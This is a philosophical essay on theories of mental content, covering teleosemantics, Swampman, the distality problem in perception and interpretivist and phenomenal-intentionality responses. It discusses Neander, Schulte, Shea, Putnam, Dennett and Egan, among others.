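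Our purposes might also affect the choice between Millikan and Neander. Neander argues that scientists need the content *small dark moving thing* to explain how a frog's visual system processes information. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's view of the kimu by arguing that it makes better sense of their behaviour, since avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. If the correct content depends on which explanation we want, Putnam's conclusion returns. A teleosemanticist could avoid it by accepting both contents, one for the state's role in the visual system and the other for its role in feeding. We would then choose which content to mention, but the state would have both whatever we chose.

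### Swampman

Since etiological functions depend on history, one creature could have them while a physically identical creature has none. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide and accidentally form an exact replica of him, Swampman. Swampman walks and talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so his heart has no etiological function. On the standard teleosemantic theories, his brain states therefore have no content, and he has no beliefs.

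Most people find this hard to accept. It is even harder to accept if Swampman is conscious, and many philosophers think he would be, because consciousness doesn't seem to depend on one's past. If he has a sensation of red, presumably it seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan and Neander reply that our intuition that Swampman has thoughts is wrong. Water is H₂O, so there could never have been water without H₂O, though in 1700 it was natural to think there could. Thoughts may likewise turn out to be states with a certain history, in which case Swampman's states would only resemble thoughts. The analogy is imperfect because people readily accepted that the hidden nature of water lies in what it is made of, but are much less ready to accept that the nature of a present thought lies in the distant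 past.

Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a claim about what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen, so it doesn't matter whether an imaginary one would have thoughts. Schulte objects that this gives up the aim of reducing content to something else. If Swampman could have beliefs without a history of selection, then having beliefs can't consist in having such a history.

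Swampman has needs in the ordinary sense, since he will starve if he doesn't eat. But he has no past in which meeting those needs shaped the mechanisms he now uses. Some philosophers therefore base functions on the present rather than on history. Bence Nanay proposes that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the trait did it. On this view, Swampman's heart has a function from the start. But critics have attacked this account, and anyone who adopts it would also have to say which of the many things that would help Swampman count, which history settled in the frog's case. Those who keep the historical account can at least say that if learning can create functions, Swampman will begin to have thoughts as he learns, although neither he nor his friends will notice when this happens.

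## Why perception might represent the object and not the light

A frog's visual system responds to the fly, to the light from the fly and to the pattern on the retina, and selection kept the system because it did all of these things. Millikan can still say that the state the system produces is about food, because she looks at what the tongue mechanisms needed in order to feed the frog, which was food and not light. Theorists who look at how the visual system produces the state need another reason to say it is about the fly rather than the light or the retinal pattern. Karen Neander and Peter Schulte have each proposed one, and Nicholas Shea has made a third proposal that is closer to Millikan's. All three proposals rely on more than probabilities, so Roche and Sober's negative result doesn't apply to them.

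None of the three claims to explain beliefs. The review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* describes her book as a theory of nonconceptual perception only, Schulte has the same aim, and Shea sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states. So these theories don't directly explain why Ann's belief is about a dog. But they are relevant to Feser's claim that nothing in the physical world marks out either end of any causal chain. That claim is false if a toad's visual state is about an object in front of the toad and nobody's interests make it so. Ann's thoughts might then get at least some of their content from her perceptions.

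### Light as a means

Neander accepts that a visual system has the function of responding to light. Balthazar quotes her reason in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*. A visual system responds to objects by responding to the light that hits the retina, and if selection favoured a system for doing one thing by doing another, it favoured the system for doing both. The toad's visual system therefore has two functions, responding to wormlike objects and responding to certain patterns of light. On the simplest version of her theory, its state would represent both the objects and the light.

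Her 2017 book, *A Mark of the Mental*, chooses between them based on how the two functions are related. The toad's visual system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to wormlike objects, and not the other way around. When the dependence runs in only one direction like this, the state represents the object. Other organs show the same one-way relation. A heart, for example, contracts as a means of moving blood.

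In Garson's version of the rule, the content is the further of two causes if the nearer one carries information about it but not the other way round. The pattern on the toad's retina carries information about the worm, but the worm carries none about the pattern, since there may be no toad looking at it.

Taken alone, this test would go too far. The dog in Ann's field carries the information that it had two parents, but the parents don't carry the information that this dog exists, because they might never have had puppies. By that test, perception would represent the parents rather than the dog, and the grandparents rather than the parents. This doesn't follow, because the only candidates are things the system has the function of responding to. An animal that avoids dogs gains from responding to where the dog is now. It would have gained just as much if dogs had no parents, so selection didn't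 favour its visual system for responding to the dog's parents.

Schulte thinks Neander's rule still goes too far, but in a different way. He imagines bugs that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that catch these bugs only when they are red. The habit spread because toads need potassium. These toads respond to the potassium by responding to the red colour, so by Neander's rule their perceptual state represents a potassium-rich snack. But Neander holds that perception represents surface properties such as colour and shape, and not hidden ones. Garson concludes that Neander has to change either the rule or her view about hidden properties.

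Garson also thinks the example has nothing to do with the distality problem. He says everyone agrees that the state is about the bug, and the only question is which property it represents the bug as having. That is the vertical problem, as with the frog. But the cases are not quite alike, because the nutrients in an ordinary fly don't make it dark, whereas the potassium makes the bug red. The potassium is therefore an earlier link in the causal chain than the colour, though both are in the same animal. Even if Neander's rule selects a cause too far back within the bug, it doesn't select the bug's parents.

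### One size at two distances

Neander accepts that the toad's visual system has the function of responding to a particular kind of light pattern, but Schulte denies it. His argument relies on *constancy mechanisms*, perceptual processes that keep their output the same when the stimulation from an object changes but the object does not. For example, white paper looks white in both sunlight and a dim room, although far less light reaches the eye from it in the room.

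Size constancy is easy to work out with numbers. Suppose Ann looks at a man who is 1.8 m tall, and her eyes are level with his middle. If $h$ is his height and $d$ his distance, the angle he fills in her view is

$$\theta = 2\arctan\left(\frac{h}{2d}\right)$$

At 3 m this is about 33 degrees, and at 6 m it is about 17 degrees. The angle has nearly halved, yet he doesn't look as if he has shrunk. To keep his apparent size the same, Ann's visual system has to take account of distance as well, in effect by computing

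$$h = 2d\tan\left(\frac{\theta}{2}\right)$$

which gives 1.8 m in both cases. A child who is 0.9 m tall and stands 3 m away also fills 17 degrees, but she looks half as tall as the man does. So the same angle can lead to different outputs, and different angles can lead to the same one. The system can also make mistakes. If poor light led it to treat the man at 6 m as if he were at 3 m, it would register a height of 0.9 m, and this would be wrong about the man even though it had registered the angle correctly.

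Schulte's own example, which Balthazar quotes, is the toad. The same neurons respond to an object 1 cm high whether its image covers 2 degrees of the retina or 32. Schulte argues that no single type of retinal pattern normally causes them to fire. The only external thing that is always present in normal cases is the object, so the system has the function of responding to the object and not the function of responding to any one pattern. The case of the man looks like this:

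```
                   ┌─→ 33° at the eye, signs of 3 m ─┐
his parents → man ─┤                                 ├─→ state
                   └─→ 17° at the eye, signs of 6 m ─┘
```

The argument depends on the constancy mechanism having operated while selection shaped the system. Balthazar imagines a species with such a mechanism whose ancestors always lived in exactly the same conditions. So the same pattern of light was present every time, as was the object, and the mechanism never had any variation to correct for. He considers this a minor objection because Schulte could probably modify his theory to avoid it, or accept the result.

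Schulte also considers only external causes. This excludes neural states at or after the point where the routes in the diagram meet again inside Ann's brain, which could be just as constant as the man. He could perhaps give a better reason for excluding them by applying the theory to the first state at which the routes meet, because the routes share no earlier neural state. But he would then need to say more about the later states that receive input from it.

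### A list of light patterns

Perhaps the state represents *an angle of 33 degrees with signs of a distance of 3 m, or an angle of 17 degrees with signs of 6 m*, and so on for every other distance. In normal conditions, something on this list is present whenever the man is, so constancy alone doesn't rule out the list as the state's content. Schulte therefore adds that a perceptual state represents its most natural normal cause, meaning the least disjunctive one. A height of 1.8 m is less disjunctive because it is a single property, while the list is very long and its members have nothing obvious in common except that something 1.8 m tall would produce them.

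Garson thinks this is the right result but that Schulte simply stipulates it. He prefers a proposal from 1986, when Dretske had begun to appeal to functions. Like Schulte, Dretske relied on several routes from an object to the same inner state, but he did not restrict them to constancy within one sense. For example, the sight of a rattlesnake and the sound of its rattle might trigger the same state. Garson says that Schulte argues in essentially the same way, so Schulte needs to give a reason for the restriction. Schulte could reply that he only wants a theory of perception, but Garson thinks a more general theory is better if it works equally well.

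Dretske dealt with the list by appealing to learning. Suppose a kangaroo rat can recognise rattlesnakes by sight and sound, and later learns to recognise them by smell. At any time, a finite list of stimuli can set off its "snake" state, but learning changes that list while the snake stays the same. Garson adds that the rat's function is to respond to whatever stimuli learning recruits, and never to the current list.

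Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms fail. He also says that the Dretskean alternative faces an empirical problem and a problem about response functions that change. There are difficulties of both kinds. A toad's preference for wormlike stripes is unlearned, and toads probably don't recruit new triggers for the neurons involved. If they don't, Dretske's answer to the list doesn't work for toads. (Dretske accepted a similar result for a bacterium that has only one way of detecting magnetic north.) And if learning can create new functions, as most teleosemanticists believe, the rat may now have the function of responding to the look, the rattle or the smell, which is again a finite list. Garson's wording doesn't quite show that the rat represents the snake either, since the function he describes is still a function of responding to stimuli.

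Schulte needs another condition to exclude causes earlier in the chain than the man. The man's parents are among the causes of Ann's state whatever his distance, and they are no more disjunctive than he is. Schulte says that where several causes are equally natural, the state represents the most immediate one. This condition selects the red colour over the potassium and the man over his parents. Garson sees no need for it, because he thinks it deals only with the vertical problem. He may be right about the potassium, but the man and his parents are separate objects. Dretske's proposal needs a similar condition, since the snake's parents are also a common cause of its look and its rattle.

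The diagram suggests a less arbitrary way to state such a condition, which is that a perceptual state represents the last thing that all the routes to it share before they divide. In the diagram, that is the man. This condition also offers an answer to Feser's question about the photon halfway between the cat and the observer's eye. The cat is on every route by which a cat can produce that state, while the photon is on only one of them. If no other light is available, the light switch is on every route too, but it comes before the cat and so is not the last thing they share.

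### What stays the same in the light

Balthazar's main objection is that some feature of the light may also stay the same. He supposes that a white surface reflects all the light that falls on it and a grey surface next to it reflects half. The amount of light that reaches the eye from each surface is the amount that falls on it multiplied by the share it reflects. An early theory of colour constancy held that the visual system treats the brightest region in view as white and judges the other regions against it.

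| Light falling on the surfaces | From the white surface | From the grey surface | Which looks white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on both | 6 | 3 | White surface |
| 3 on both | 3 | 1.5 | White surface |
| 3 on white, 9 on grey | 3 | 4.5 | Grey surface |

The system is right in the first two cases because the illumination is even, and wrong in the third because it isn't. But in all three, the state that makes a surface look white occurs because the light from that surface is the brightest in view. Being the brightest in view is one fairly simple relation, not a long list of patterns, so the rule against disjunctive contents doesn't seem to exclude it.

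According to Balthazar, surface colours are not obviously more natural either. An electron in a surface absorbs a photon only if the photon's energy matches the gap between the electron's energy level and a vacant one. What the surface absorbs therefore depends on relations between energies, much as being the brightest region does. If we instead take the relevant property to be the surface's disposition to reflect light in certain proportions, that property may be disjunctive too, because many quite different physical structures can give a surface the same disposition.

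The objection also applies to the example of the man. If Ann's eyes are 0.9 m above flat ground, the horizon crosses the middle of his body at any distance, so half of his image is below the horizon whether he is 3 m or 6 m away. A visual system that judged height only by this proportion would respond to a single feature of the light that doesn't change with distance. Real visual systems use many other signs of size and distance, but the difficulty remains. Apart from what the brain has already stored, the visual system's only source of information is the light, so some property of the light, however complicated, will lead to any given output.

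Constancy alone therefore can't exclude the light. Neander's rule does better because, even if the system responds to the same feature of the light every time, what it represents depends on what it gained by doing so. If recognising white surfaces helped an animal's ancestors, the system responds to the brightest region as a means of responding to white surfaces. In the third case the animal has made a mistake, even though it correctly picked out the brightest region.

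### What explains success at a task

Shea also starts from what a system gains, but he puts it in terms of tasks. A *task function* is, roughly, an outcome that the system produces *robustly*, in response to a range of inputs and in varying circumstances. Something must also have *stabilised* the outcome, such as natural selection, learning from feedback, or the way it helps the organism survive. A state's content is the condition whose correlation with that state explains how the system performs its task, without needing a further correlation between this condition and another one. Shea calls such a correlation *unmediated* explanatory information.

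He illustrates it with a toy device that moves along a line and has to stop at a power source. Suppose the device is at position 2 and the source is at position 9. One internal component, $r$, tracks the device's position, and another, $t$, tracks the source's position. A third computes the difference, $\delta = t - r = 7$. A fourth sets the speed in proportion to $\delta$, so the device slows down as it nears the source and stops when $\delta$ is zero.

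The value of $r$ correlates with the device's position, and it may well correlate more strongly with activity in the sensor that detects the position. But position directly explains how the device reaches the source, whereas sensor activity explains it only if we add that sensor activity correlates with position. So $r$ represents the device's position and not the state of its sensor. Shea doesn't determine content by the strongest correlation, the criterion that led several probabilistic theories to imply that perception represents the retina.

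The same test excludes the dog's parents. If a child learns to call a dog because doing so tends to go well, the dog's presence helps to explain why it goes well. The parents' existence explains this only if we add that the dog is now in front of the child. Schulte needs one condition to exclude the light and another to exclude causes beyond the man, while Shea excludes both the light and the parents for the same reason.

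Shea can do this because he doesn't trace the state's causes backwards. Suppose a patch of sunlight on the ground sets off a state in a frog, and prey usually lands on the patch a moment later. If the state helps the frog catch that prey, it represents the prey, even though the prey didn't cause it. Shea accepts Millikan's verdict about the kimu for the same reason. So his theory answers the objection partly by giving up the causal theorist's original idea that a state is about one of its causes.

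But success has a causal chain too. A rat in a maze finds the food, eats it and digests it, and changes in its brain strengthen the habit that led it there. Why isn't the rat's state about sugar in its blood, which is closer to those changes than the food is? Shea allows states to represent what they help to bring about, as an instruction does, but he says that not all the states in a system can be of this kind. Explaining how the rat sets off in the right direction from different places also requires some of its states to correlate with conditions that they don't bring about. The rat's present location can be such a condition, unlike sugar that will enter its blood later.

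Shea admits that some indeterminacy remains. The toy device's state $t$ might represent the location of a power source or the location of something worth reaching, and he thinks we should expect this in such a simple system. Papic takes such problems more seriously in her 2024/25 doctoral thesis, *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*. She examines causal theories of reference, teleosemantic theories and theories based on conscious experience, and finds that none of them isolates what gives representations their contents. She also observes that the problem often returns when philosophers refine a theory to avoid it. But she wants to account for the definite meanings of words and thoughts, which Shea doesn't attempt here. Both descriptions of $t$ also concern the object at the far end of the causal chain rather than the device's sensor.

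### Do means and explanations depend on us?

People use means to achieve their purposes, and people ask for explanations, so these theories may have reintroduced interests unnoticed. Neander (2015) is well aware of this danger. In *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, she argues against philosophers who let the content of a state depend on what researchers are trying to explain, because a researcher who aims to explain vision rather than how geese fly is already in a state with one content rather than another. This argument is very close to Feser's charge of circularity, so Neander's own theory must not depend on anyone's aims either.

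Neander can explain "as a means of" without mentioning aims. If wormlike patterns of light had not been correlated with prey, responding to them would not have helped toads survive. If toads had found the same prey by smell, they would have benefited just as much without responding to those patterns. This difference between the prey and the light depends on how toads would have fared, not on what anyone wants from them. The same test gives potassium as the content in Schulte's example, so Neander would still have to accept that result or add a further condition.

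The philosopher Frances Egan has made a similar objection to Shea. She grants that a state may have many objective causal relations to its surroundings, but thinks Shea relies on our interests when he prefers the unmediated ones. Shea replies with the example of a cell in a rat's brain that fires when the rat is at a certain place in a maze. The firing also correlates with a black dot on the floor there and with the angles between the landmarks visible from there. Setting off in a certain direction led the rat to food because of where it was, not because of the dot or the angles. Shea says that "unmediated explanation" is just shorthand for causal facts like this one. Similarly, an everyday object's volume tends to go with its mass, but the mass makes the scales tip, regardless of which we find easier to use in an explanation.

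This seems to be the best reply, though Egan could still ask why we should call this relation "representation" and not another. We choose the name, but our choice doesn't create the relation, just as deciding to ask about people's mothers' mothers doesn't make anyone a grandmother. Shea chooses this relation because robust behaviour, a process that stabilises it, and inner states that correlate with the right conditions tend to occur together in nature. He thinks this explains why so many systems use representations and why it helps us to describe them that way. He could be wrong, but his claim is about organisms and not about our interests.

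Shea adds that if causal facts in biology depend on observers, then content will be no more interest-relative than the properties that other sciences study. This may answer Egan, but it doesn't answer Putnam or Feser. Biologists can use causes that depend on their interests because they already have interests, but a theory of where content comes from can't take those interests for granted. For such a theory to work, it must be true that the rat found the food because of where the food was, even if nobody had ever been interested in rats.

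## Views that accept the objection

Several philosophers agree with Popper, Putnam and Feser that causes alone do not determine that Ann's belief is about the dog rather than something else. They draw incompatible conclusions from this view, which some of them reached independently of Popper's argument. Popper and Feser think that a mind must be more than physical causes as most scientists understand them. Putnam, Daniel Dennett and Frances Egan still ascribe content but think it depends partly on the people ascribing it. John Searle, Angela Mendelovici and Uriah Kriegel think that conscious experience has definite content before anyone interprets it.

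### Popper's interacting minds

Popper imagines a station-master who believes that a train is leaving and wants to tell the signalman. He thinks that the belief exists in addition to the station-master's behaviour, and that the signalman could understand the message perfectly well but act as if he hadn't. On his interactionist view, the cat is the endpoint of the causal chain because the speaker means the cat.

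The best argument for this concerns things that can't be physical causes. When I say "Here is Mike", Mike the cat is one of the physical causes of my words. When I tell you that your argument is contradictory, no physical object has the same role. A contradiction doesn't reflect light, and I could have noticed it without hearing or reading your words. Yet noticing it makes me speak. Popper concludes that logical relations can influence a mind, which then starts physical events that had no sufficient physical cause.

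Contradictions are a difficulty for anyone who thinks that every thought is about its cause. But a simple computer program can print a warning when a list contains both a sentence and its negation, and each step has an ordinary physical cause. Popper would presumably say that the program only sorts marks and that we read them as a contradiction. If so, the argument from contradictions relies on his earlier argument about names and adds little to it.

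A non-physical intention also needs content, which raises the question of why the speaker's intention is about Mike and not another ginger cat. Popper allows that a person's realisation that Mike is here may be causally connected with Mike, though not in a purely physical way. This adds a link to the chain but doesn't explain why the realisation is about the cat. Neander describes the dualist as holding that there is no "how" to be found, because a thought simply is about what it is about.

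A dualist can reply that every explanation stops somewhere, and that physicists don't explain what electric charge consists of either. This reply is reasonable, but one can give it without positing non-physical minds. Coelho Mollo (2017), in *Content Pragmatism Defended*, points out that Tyler Burge treats representation as a basic notion of a successful science, and that this is compatible with materialism.

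### Feser's natural ends

Feser thinks that people who accept the argument have two options. They can keep the modern picture of nature, on which physical things have no purposes, and put the mind outside it, as Popper did. Or they can give up that picture and say that natural things are by their natures directed towards producing certain effects. Feser prefers the second option. On this view, a match is directed towards producing flame rather than frost. If so, some causal chains have real ends, and finding them doesn't depend on our interests. This leads him to hylemorphic dualism, on which a living thing is matter organised by a form, and the human soul is the form of the body rather than a separate thing that interacts with it.

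Directedness of this kind resembles content in one important way, because a match that nobody ever strikes is still directed towards flame, just as a belief can be about something that isn't there. The match doesn't have to think about flame to be directed towards it, so the account isn't circular. Some philosophers with no sympathy for Aristotle have said similar things. U. T. Place, a materialist, argued that dispositions such as fragility point towards events that may never happen.

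It is unclear whether this explains content or only renames it. One problem is that, on Feser's view, natural things are directed towards their effects, while Ann's belief is about one of its causes. The dog reflects light, the light changes her retina, and the retina excites a nerve. If each of these is directed towards the next, the chain has an end at every link, and none of them is directed back towards the dog.

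Feser could say instead that eyesight as a whole is for showing an animal what is around it. That would give the right answer, but it is close to teleosemantics, except that it appeals to the nature of eyesight rather than a history of selection. We could still ask why eyesight is for showing us dogs and not light. Millikan and Neander try to answer such questions by asking what would have helped an animal's ancestors. It is less clear how we could find out what eyesight is for by nature, except by relying on what we already believe it shows us.

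The Aristotelian tradition also answers that the mind understands what a dog is by taking on the form of a dog without the matter. The same form makes the animal a dog and makes the thought a thought of dogs, which gives a reason why the content is *dog* and not *retina*. However, a mind that has the form of a dog is not a dog. Followers of Aquinas say that it has the form in a different, "intentional" way, but we wanted to know how anything can be intentional. Feser can reply that he never meant to reduce content to something simpler. In that case, natural ends may explain how a causal chain could have an end independently of our interests, but the relation between the thought and the dog remains basic and unexplained.

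### Putnam and the ready-made world

Putnam rejects a view he attributes to Fodor, that sciences such as geology describe a "ready-made world" in terms that don't depend on minds, and that philosophers can then explain reference in those terms. He argues in *A Theory of Reference* that even a geologist's notion of a cause presupposes human interests. If he is right, the sciences can't supply the mind-independent terms that this explanation needs. Putnam still accepts that there are geological facts which nobody made, but he thinks it is a mistake to try to divide the facts into those that are independent of us and those that we contribute.

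Putnam's best argument against explaining reference from outside comes from logic, and he summarises it in *Materialism and Relativism*, the next chapter of *Renewing Philosophy*. We can reinterpret all the words of a language so that "cherry" refers to cats and "mat" to trees, yet every sentence keeps its truth conditions. For example, suppose we pair each thing with a partner, and Mike's partner is a certain tree. We then reinterpret each name to refer to the partner of its usual bearer, and "furry" to apply to whatever has a furry partner. "Mike is furry" is now about a tree, but it is true in the same circumstances as before.

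Even if we knew when every sentence was true, we wouldn't know what any single word refers to. Causal theorists reply that "Mike" refers to the cat because the cat, not the tree, causes us to use the name. Putnam answers that this notion of a cause already involves our interests. On his view, we settle what a word refers to by interpreting the language as a whole, and we have to judge which interpretations are reasonable. He doesn't think a physical relation can replace that judgement.

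The main difficulty is that there were once no people and no interests. If statements about causes presuppose creatures with interests, it is hard to see how such statements could explain where those creatures came from. Putnam could reply that a statement we make today, in our own terms, can be true of a time when nobody could have made it. That is surely right, but it doesn't explain how the first thought came to be about anything. Putnam regards the demand for such an explanation as a "reductionist dream" that we should give up. He avoids circularity because he doesn't offer a theory of where content comes from.

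### Dennett's patterns

Dennett starts from how we predict what people will do. We suppose that Ann is rational, work out what she ought to believe and want given her situation, and expect her to act accordingly. He calls this the *intentional stance*. According to a definition quoted by Stich (2011) in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an intentional system is anything towards which we can successfully take this stance. Whether we succeed is, on this definition, a practical matter, separate from whether the thing *really* has beliefs.

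Dennett didn't think this made every interpretation as good as any other. *Interpretivism* notes that he distanced himself from the view that having a belief is like having style or talent, which he took to involve some sort of relativism. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he proposed that data contain a real pattern if they have a description shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone can produce that description. A list of the movements of every particle in Ann's body that evening would be enormously long, but "She thinks there's a dog, and she likes dogs" is short and predicts that she will call out and be surprised when the animal bolts.

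On this view, the dog is the endpoint of the causal chain because describing Ann as thinking about the dog works best. Her retinal image changes with every step, but she keeps walking towards the same animal. We could predict the same steps by inventing beliefs and desires about patterns of light, but they would be far more complicated. Her behaviour also gives us a reason to say that she thought *dog* and not *thing that looks like a dog*, since she takes it back when she gets close enough to see a fox.

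Dennett gives the example of a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. A certain Panamanian coin also triggers the machine's "quarter" state. In New York, that is an error, but if the owners move the machine to Panama because it accepts the local coin, the same state is correct. Nobody supposes that the state has a deeper meaning. Dennett thinks our mental states have no deeper meaning either, though they were shaped by natural selection rather than by engineers.

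Two interpretations of a person might predict their behavior equally well. Dennett accepts that there is then no further fact about what the person believes, which many people find hard to accept about their own thoughts. It is also unclear how real he thinks beliefs are. *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?* discusses a 1987 passage in which he describes an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, though talk of them is "practically indispensable". That is hard to reconcile with his appeal to real patterns four years later. If a pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it, then something besides our interests singles out the dog, and Dennett accepts less of the objection than he first seemed to.

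### Egan's gloss

Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* begins with how scientists explain abilities such as reaching for a cup. One theory divides this task into three computations. The brain works out the hand's position from the joint angles, subtracts that from the cup's position, and converts the difference into changes in the angles. A sailor could use the same subtraction to find the course to buried treasure. So the mathematical description of what the mechanism does doesn't refer to hands or cups.

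Egan counts this mathematical description as part of the theory proper, together with general facts about the organism's normal surroundings. When a scientist adds that one state represents the hand and another the cup, she supplies what Egan calls a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the mathematics with the ability it is meant to explain. Of the things that correlate with a state and matter to how the system uses it, she picks the one that most helps her explanation, and her choice makes the cup the endpoint of the causal chain.

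In one imaginary case, a visual mechanism on Earth has states that correlate with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an exact duplicate has states that correlate with shadows, and this helps the creatures there to see. A textbook writer covering both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", meaning both edges and shadows. This term would be just as scientifically respectable as "edges", but readers on Earth would find the book harder to use. In Egan's view, the choice between the two words depends on what suits the readers.

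Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, argues that even if we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. Many candidate contents are plainly wrong, given how the toad works and where it lives. Egan could agree that these are wrong, since she also restricts the choice. But she needs a reason to think that our interests, and not some fact we haven't yet identified, determine which of the remaining candidates is correct.

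William Bechtel objects that treating content as a gloss doesn't fit what scientists do. The researchers who studied cells that fire when a rat is at a particular place were trying to find out what the cells represent, which would have been a strange project if content were only a gloss. Coelho Mollo replies that the rat's ability to find its way around guided their research, and that they could have used talk of representation just to help them search. A notion can guide research without being part of the final explanation, but this doesn't show that content is such a notion.

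### Whether interpreters need interpreters

Egan's scientist wants to explain something, and Neander's charge of circularity was that such an aim already has content. If that content comes from a second scientist's aims, we need a third scientist to give those aims content, and so on. If the first scientist's aim has content with no explanation, Neander thinks this looks a lot like dualism.

We could limit Egan's view to states of parts of the brain, as Coelho Mollo does, and say that whole people have content in some other way. This is consistent, but as Neander says, we would then need an account of that other way to explain cases such as Ann's belief. Egan herself can't easily accept the limit, because she states in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that ascribing content to mental states always depends on what serves some purpose, and her examples include thoughts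 of Paris and Napoleon.

Orlandi explains how this is supposed to work for beliefs by comparing them to temperatures. When we say that a room is at 20°C, we use a number to pick out a physical condition, but the room contains no number. In the same way, we use the sentence "there is a dog" to pick out a causal condition in Ann. Orlandi doubts the comparison because Celsius and Fahrenheit are equally good scales, while ascribing the wrong belief to Ann will lead us to expect the wrong behaviour.

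In the comments on Egan's summary, a reader objects that a theorist who calls something a "prey-catching mechanism" has already interpreted it. Egan replies that we may describe what we want to explain in terms of content even if the explanation doesn't use those terms. This reply seems right for a theory of frogs, but it helps less when we want to explain how anyone can interpret anything.

Egan's best reply is probably that the scientist's aims are also causal conditions, which we describe as aims because doing so is useful. The scientist's brain works the same way whether or not anyone describes it, so no endless series of interpreters has to exist first. But then it is never simply true that anyone has an aim, or that a description is useful for achieving one. Egan says she is not an eliminativist, someone who thinks we should stop ascribing content altogether. Still, if she stops the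 regress this way, nothing has content in the way Ann's belief seemed to.

Dennett is in a better position because he can avoid the regress, but only by relying on patterns in behaviour instead of on anyone's interest in them. The pattern in Ann's behaviour exists whether or not anyone interprets it. Her interpreters have beliefs because of patterns in their own behaviour, but her pattern doesn't depend on theirs. We would need an interpreter to settle the content of Ann's beliefs only if several patterns were equally good, and Dennett says that nothing settles it in that case.

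One might object that "predicts" already involves content, since a prediction is about what will happen. Dennett could answer that the regular relation between Ann's movements and dogs exists before anyone uses it to make a prediction. But this relation is presumably causal, so he would then have to concede something to the causal theorist.

### Content from conscious experience

The regress would also stop if some states had definite content without anyone's interpreting them. Searle, Mendelovici and Kriegel believe that conscious experiences are such states. Searle argued for this in 1987 in reply to W. V. Quine, who imagined a translator among people who say "gavagai" when a rabbit is near. Quine held that nothing in their behaviour could settle whether the word means *rabbit* or *undetached rabbit part*. Searle answered that each of us knows in our own case that meaning one differs from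 meaning the other, so a theory based on outward behaviour leaves something out if it can't account for the difference.

Likewise, Ann's experience is of an animal across the field, not of her retina or the light travelling to her. She doesn't infer this from a theory of what causes her experience. On this view, how things seem to her determines the endpoint of the causal chain, and most people will find this appealing.

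But how things look to Ann can't settle which of the identical twins, Judy or Trudy, she is seeing, because they look exactly alike. Searle argues in *Intentionality* (1983) that a visual experience represents its object as causing that very experience, so Ann's experience is of Judy if Judy is causing it. Causes then help to determine which twin Ann sees, but only because her experience already represents causation. This is ingenious, though it is hard to believe that a baby's experience represents anything so complicated. Mendelovici instead separates content from reference. On this view, Ann's experience settles what things would have to be like to match it, but which person it refers to is a further question. A causal theorist could accept this distinction and still offer an account of reference.

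Unconscious states are another problem. Ann doesn't stop believing that Paris is in France when she falls asleep, and scientists describe much of her unconscious visual processing in terms of content. Searle allows an unconscious state to have content only if it could become conscious. Mendelovici doubts that most unconscious states have any content. Kriegel proposed in 2011 that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would assign to it. This doesn't start a regress, because the interpreter's own conscious states already have content.

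Terence Horgan and George Graham hope that the contents of conscious states will serve as "anchor points". They suggest that only one way of assigning content to our other states will both fit these and make us rational. Egan objects that scientists don't proceed like this. C. R. Gallistel studied where the Tunisian desert ant succeeded and failed in finding its way, and concluded that it keeps a record of its own position. He didn't need to ask whether ants are conscious. His work shows how scientists find out what a state represents, which Shea distinguished from what makes the state represent it. Experience may still play a part in the latter. But even if Horgan and Graham are right about people, they must either show that ants have experiences or explain the content of the ant's record differently.

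Basing content on consciousness may also replace one hard problem with another. Searle denied being a dualist, and held that brains cause consciousness as stomachs cause digestion. We understand digestion in some detail, but nobody can yet say why a certain pattern of neural firing should make it seem to Ann that there is a dog in the field.

### A machine that nobody interprets

Suppose all humans have died, and a solar-powered rover is still driving around a desert. One of its internal states occurs when a rock is ahead and makes the rover steer around it. Does that state represent the rock?

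On Popper's view, only the rover's builders could describe anything with it, so the state now represents nothing, though it may still work as a signal. Feser would probably agree about the rover, because Aristotelians usually hold that a machine has only the purpose its makers gave it. But they would say that a frog's eyesight is naturally directed towards its surroundings, so a frog in the same desert could perceive a fly with nobody there to say so. Putnam might point out that we are interpreting the rover as we imagine it. He would allow us to say that it detects rocks, but not to ask what would be true of it from no point of view.

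Searle and Mendelovici would say that if the rover isn't conscious, its state has no content of its own, however well it avoids rocks. Kriegel could say that the state has content even then, since an ideal interpreter doesn't have to exist for it to be true that one would assign a content to the state.

Dennett would say that the state represents a rock to the extent that we could predict the rover's movements by treating it as believing that a rock is there. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises the essay that Dennett considered the main statement of his view. It recommends the same approach to agency, which is to ask how much sense it makes to consider a system an agent rather than whether it is one.

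On Egan's view, the rover would keep computing and its states would still correlate with rocks, which is enough to explain why it avoids them. But a state is accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss that serves some purpose, and nobody in the desert has a use for one. Egan would also have to say that the frog's states are neither accurate nor mistaken when nobody has a use for a gloss.

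## Whether causation depends on interests

The rover in the empty desert would have driven straight on if the rock had not been there. That seems true even though nobody is left to care about rovers or rocks. Putnam would agree that it is true, but he thinks that such statements, like statements about what caused an explosion, presuppose the interests of the people who make them. He may be right about how people use the word "cause", but a causal theory of content is circular only if the relation it uses also depends on people's interests.

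### All the causes and "the cause"

Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, call the concept of causation used in much of the philosophical literature "egalitarian". On this concept, the causes of an email being sent include both the author's pressing "send" and the flow of electricity to the laptop, and neither is more of a cause than the other. This is close to Putnam's notion of a contributory cause. John Stuart Mill thought that the real cause of an event was the whole set of conditions that produced it. David Lewis called singling out one cause "invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about how we do it.

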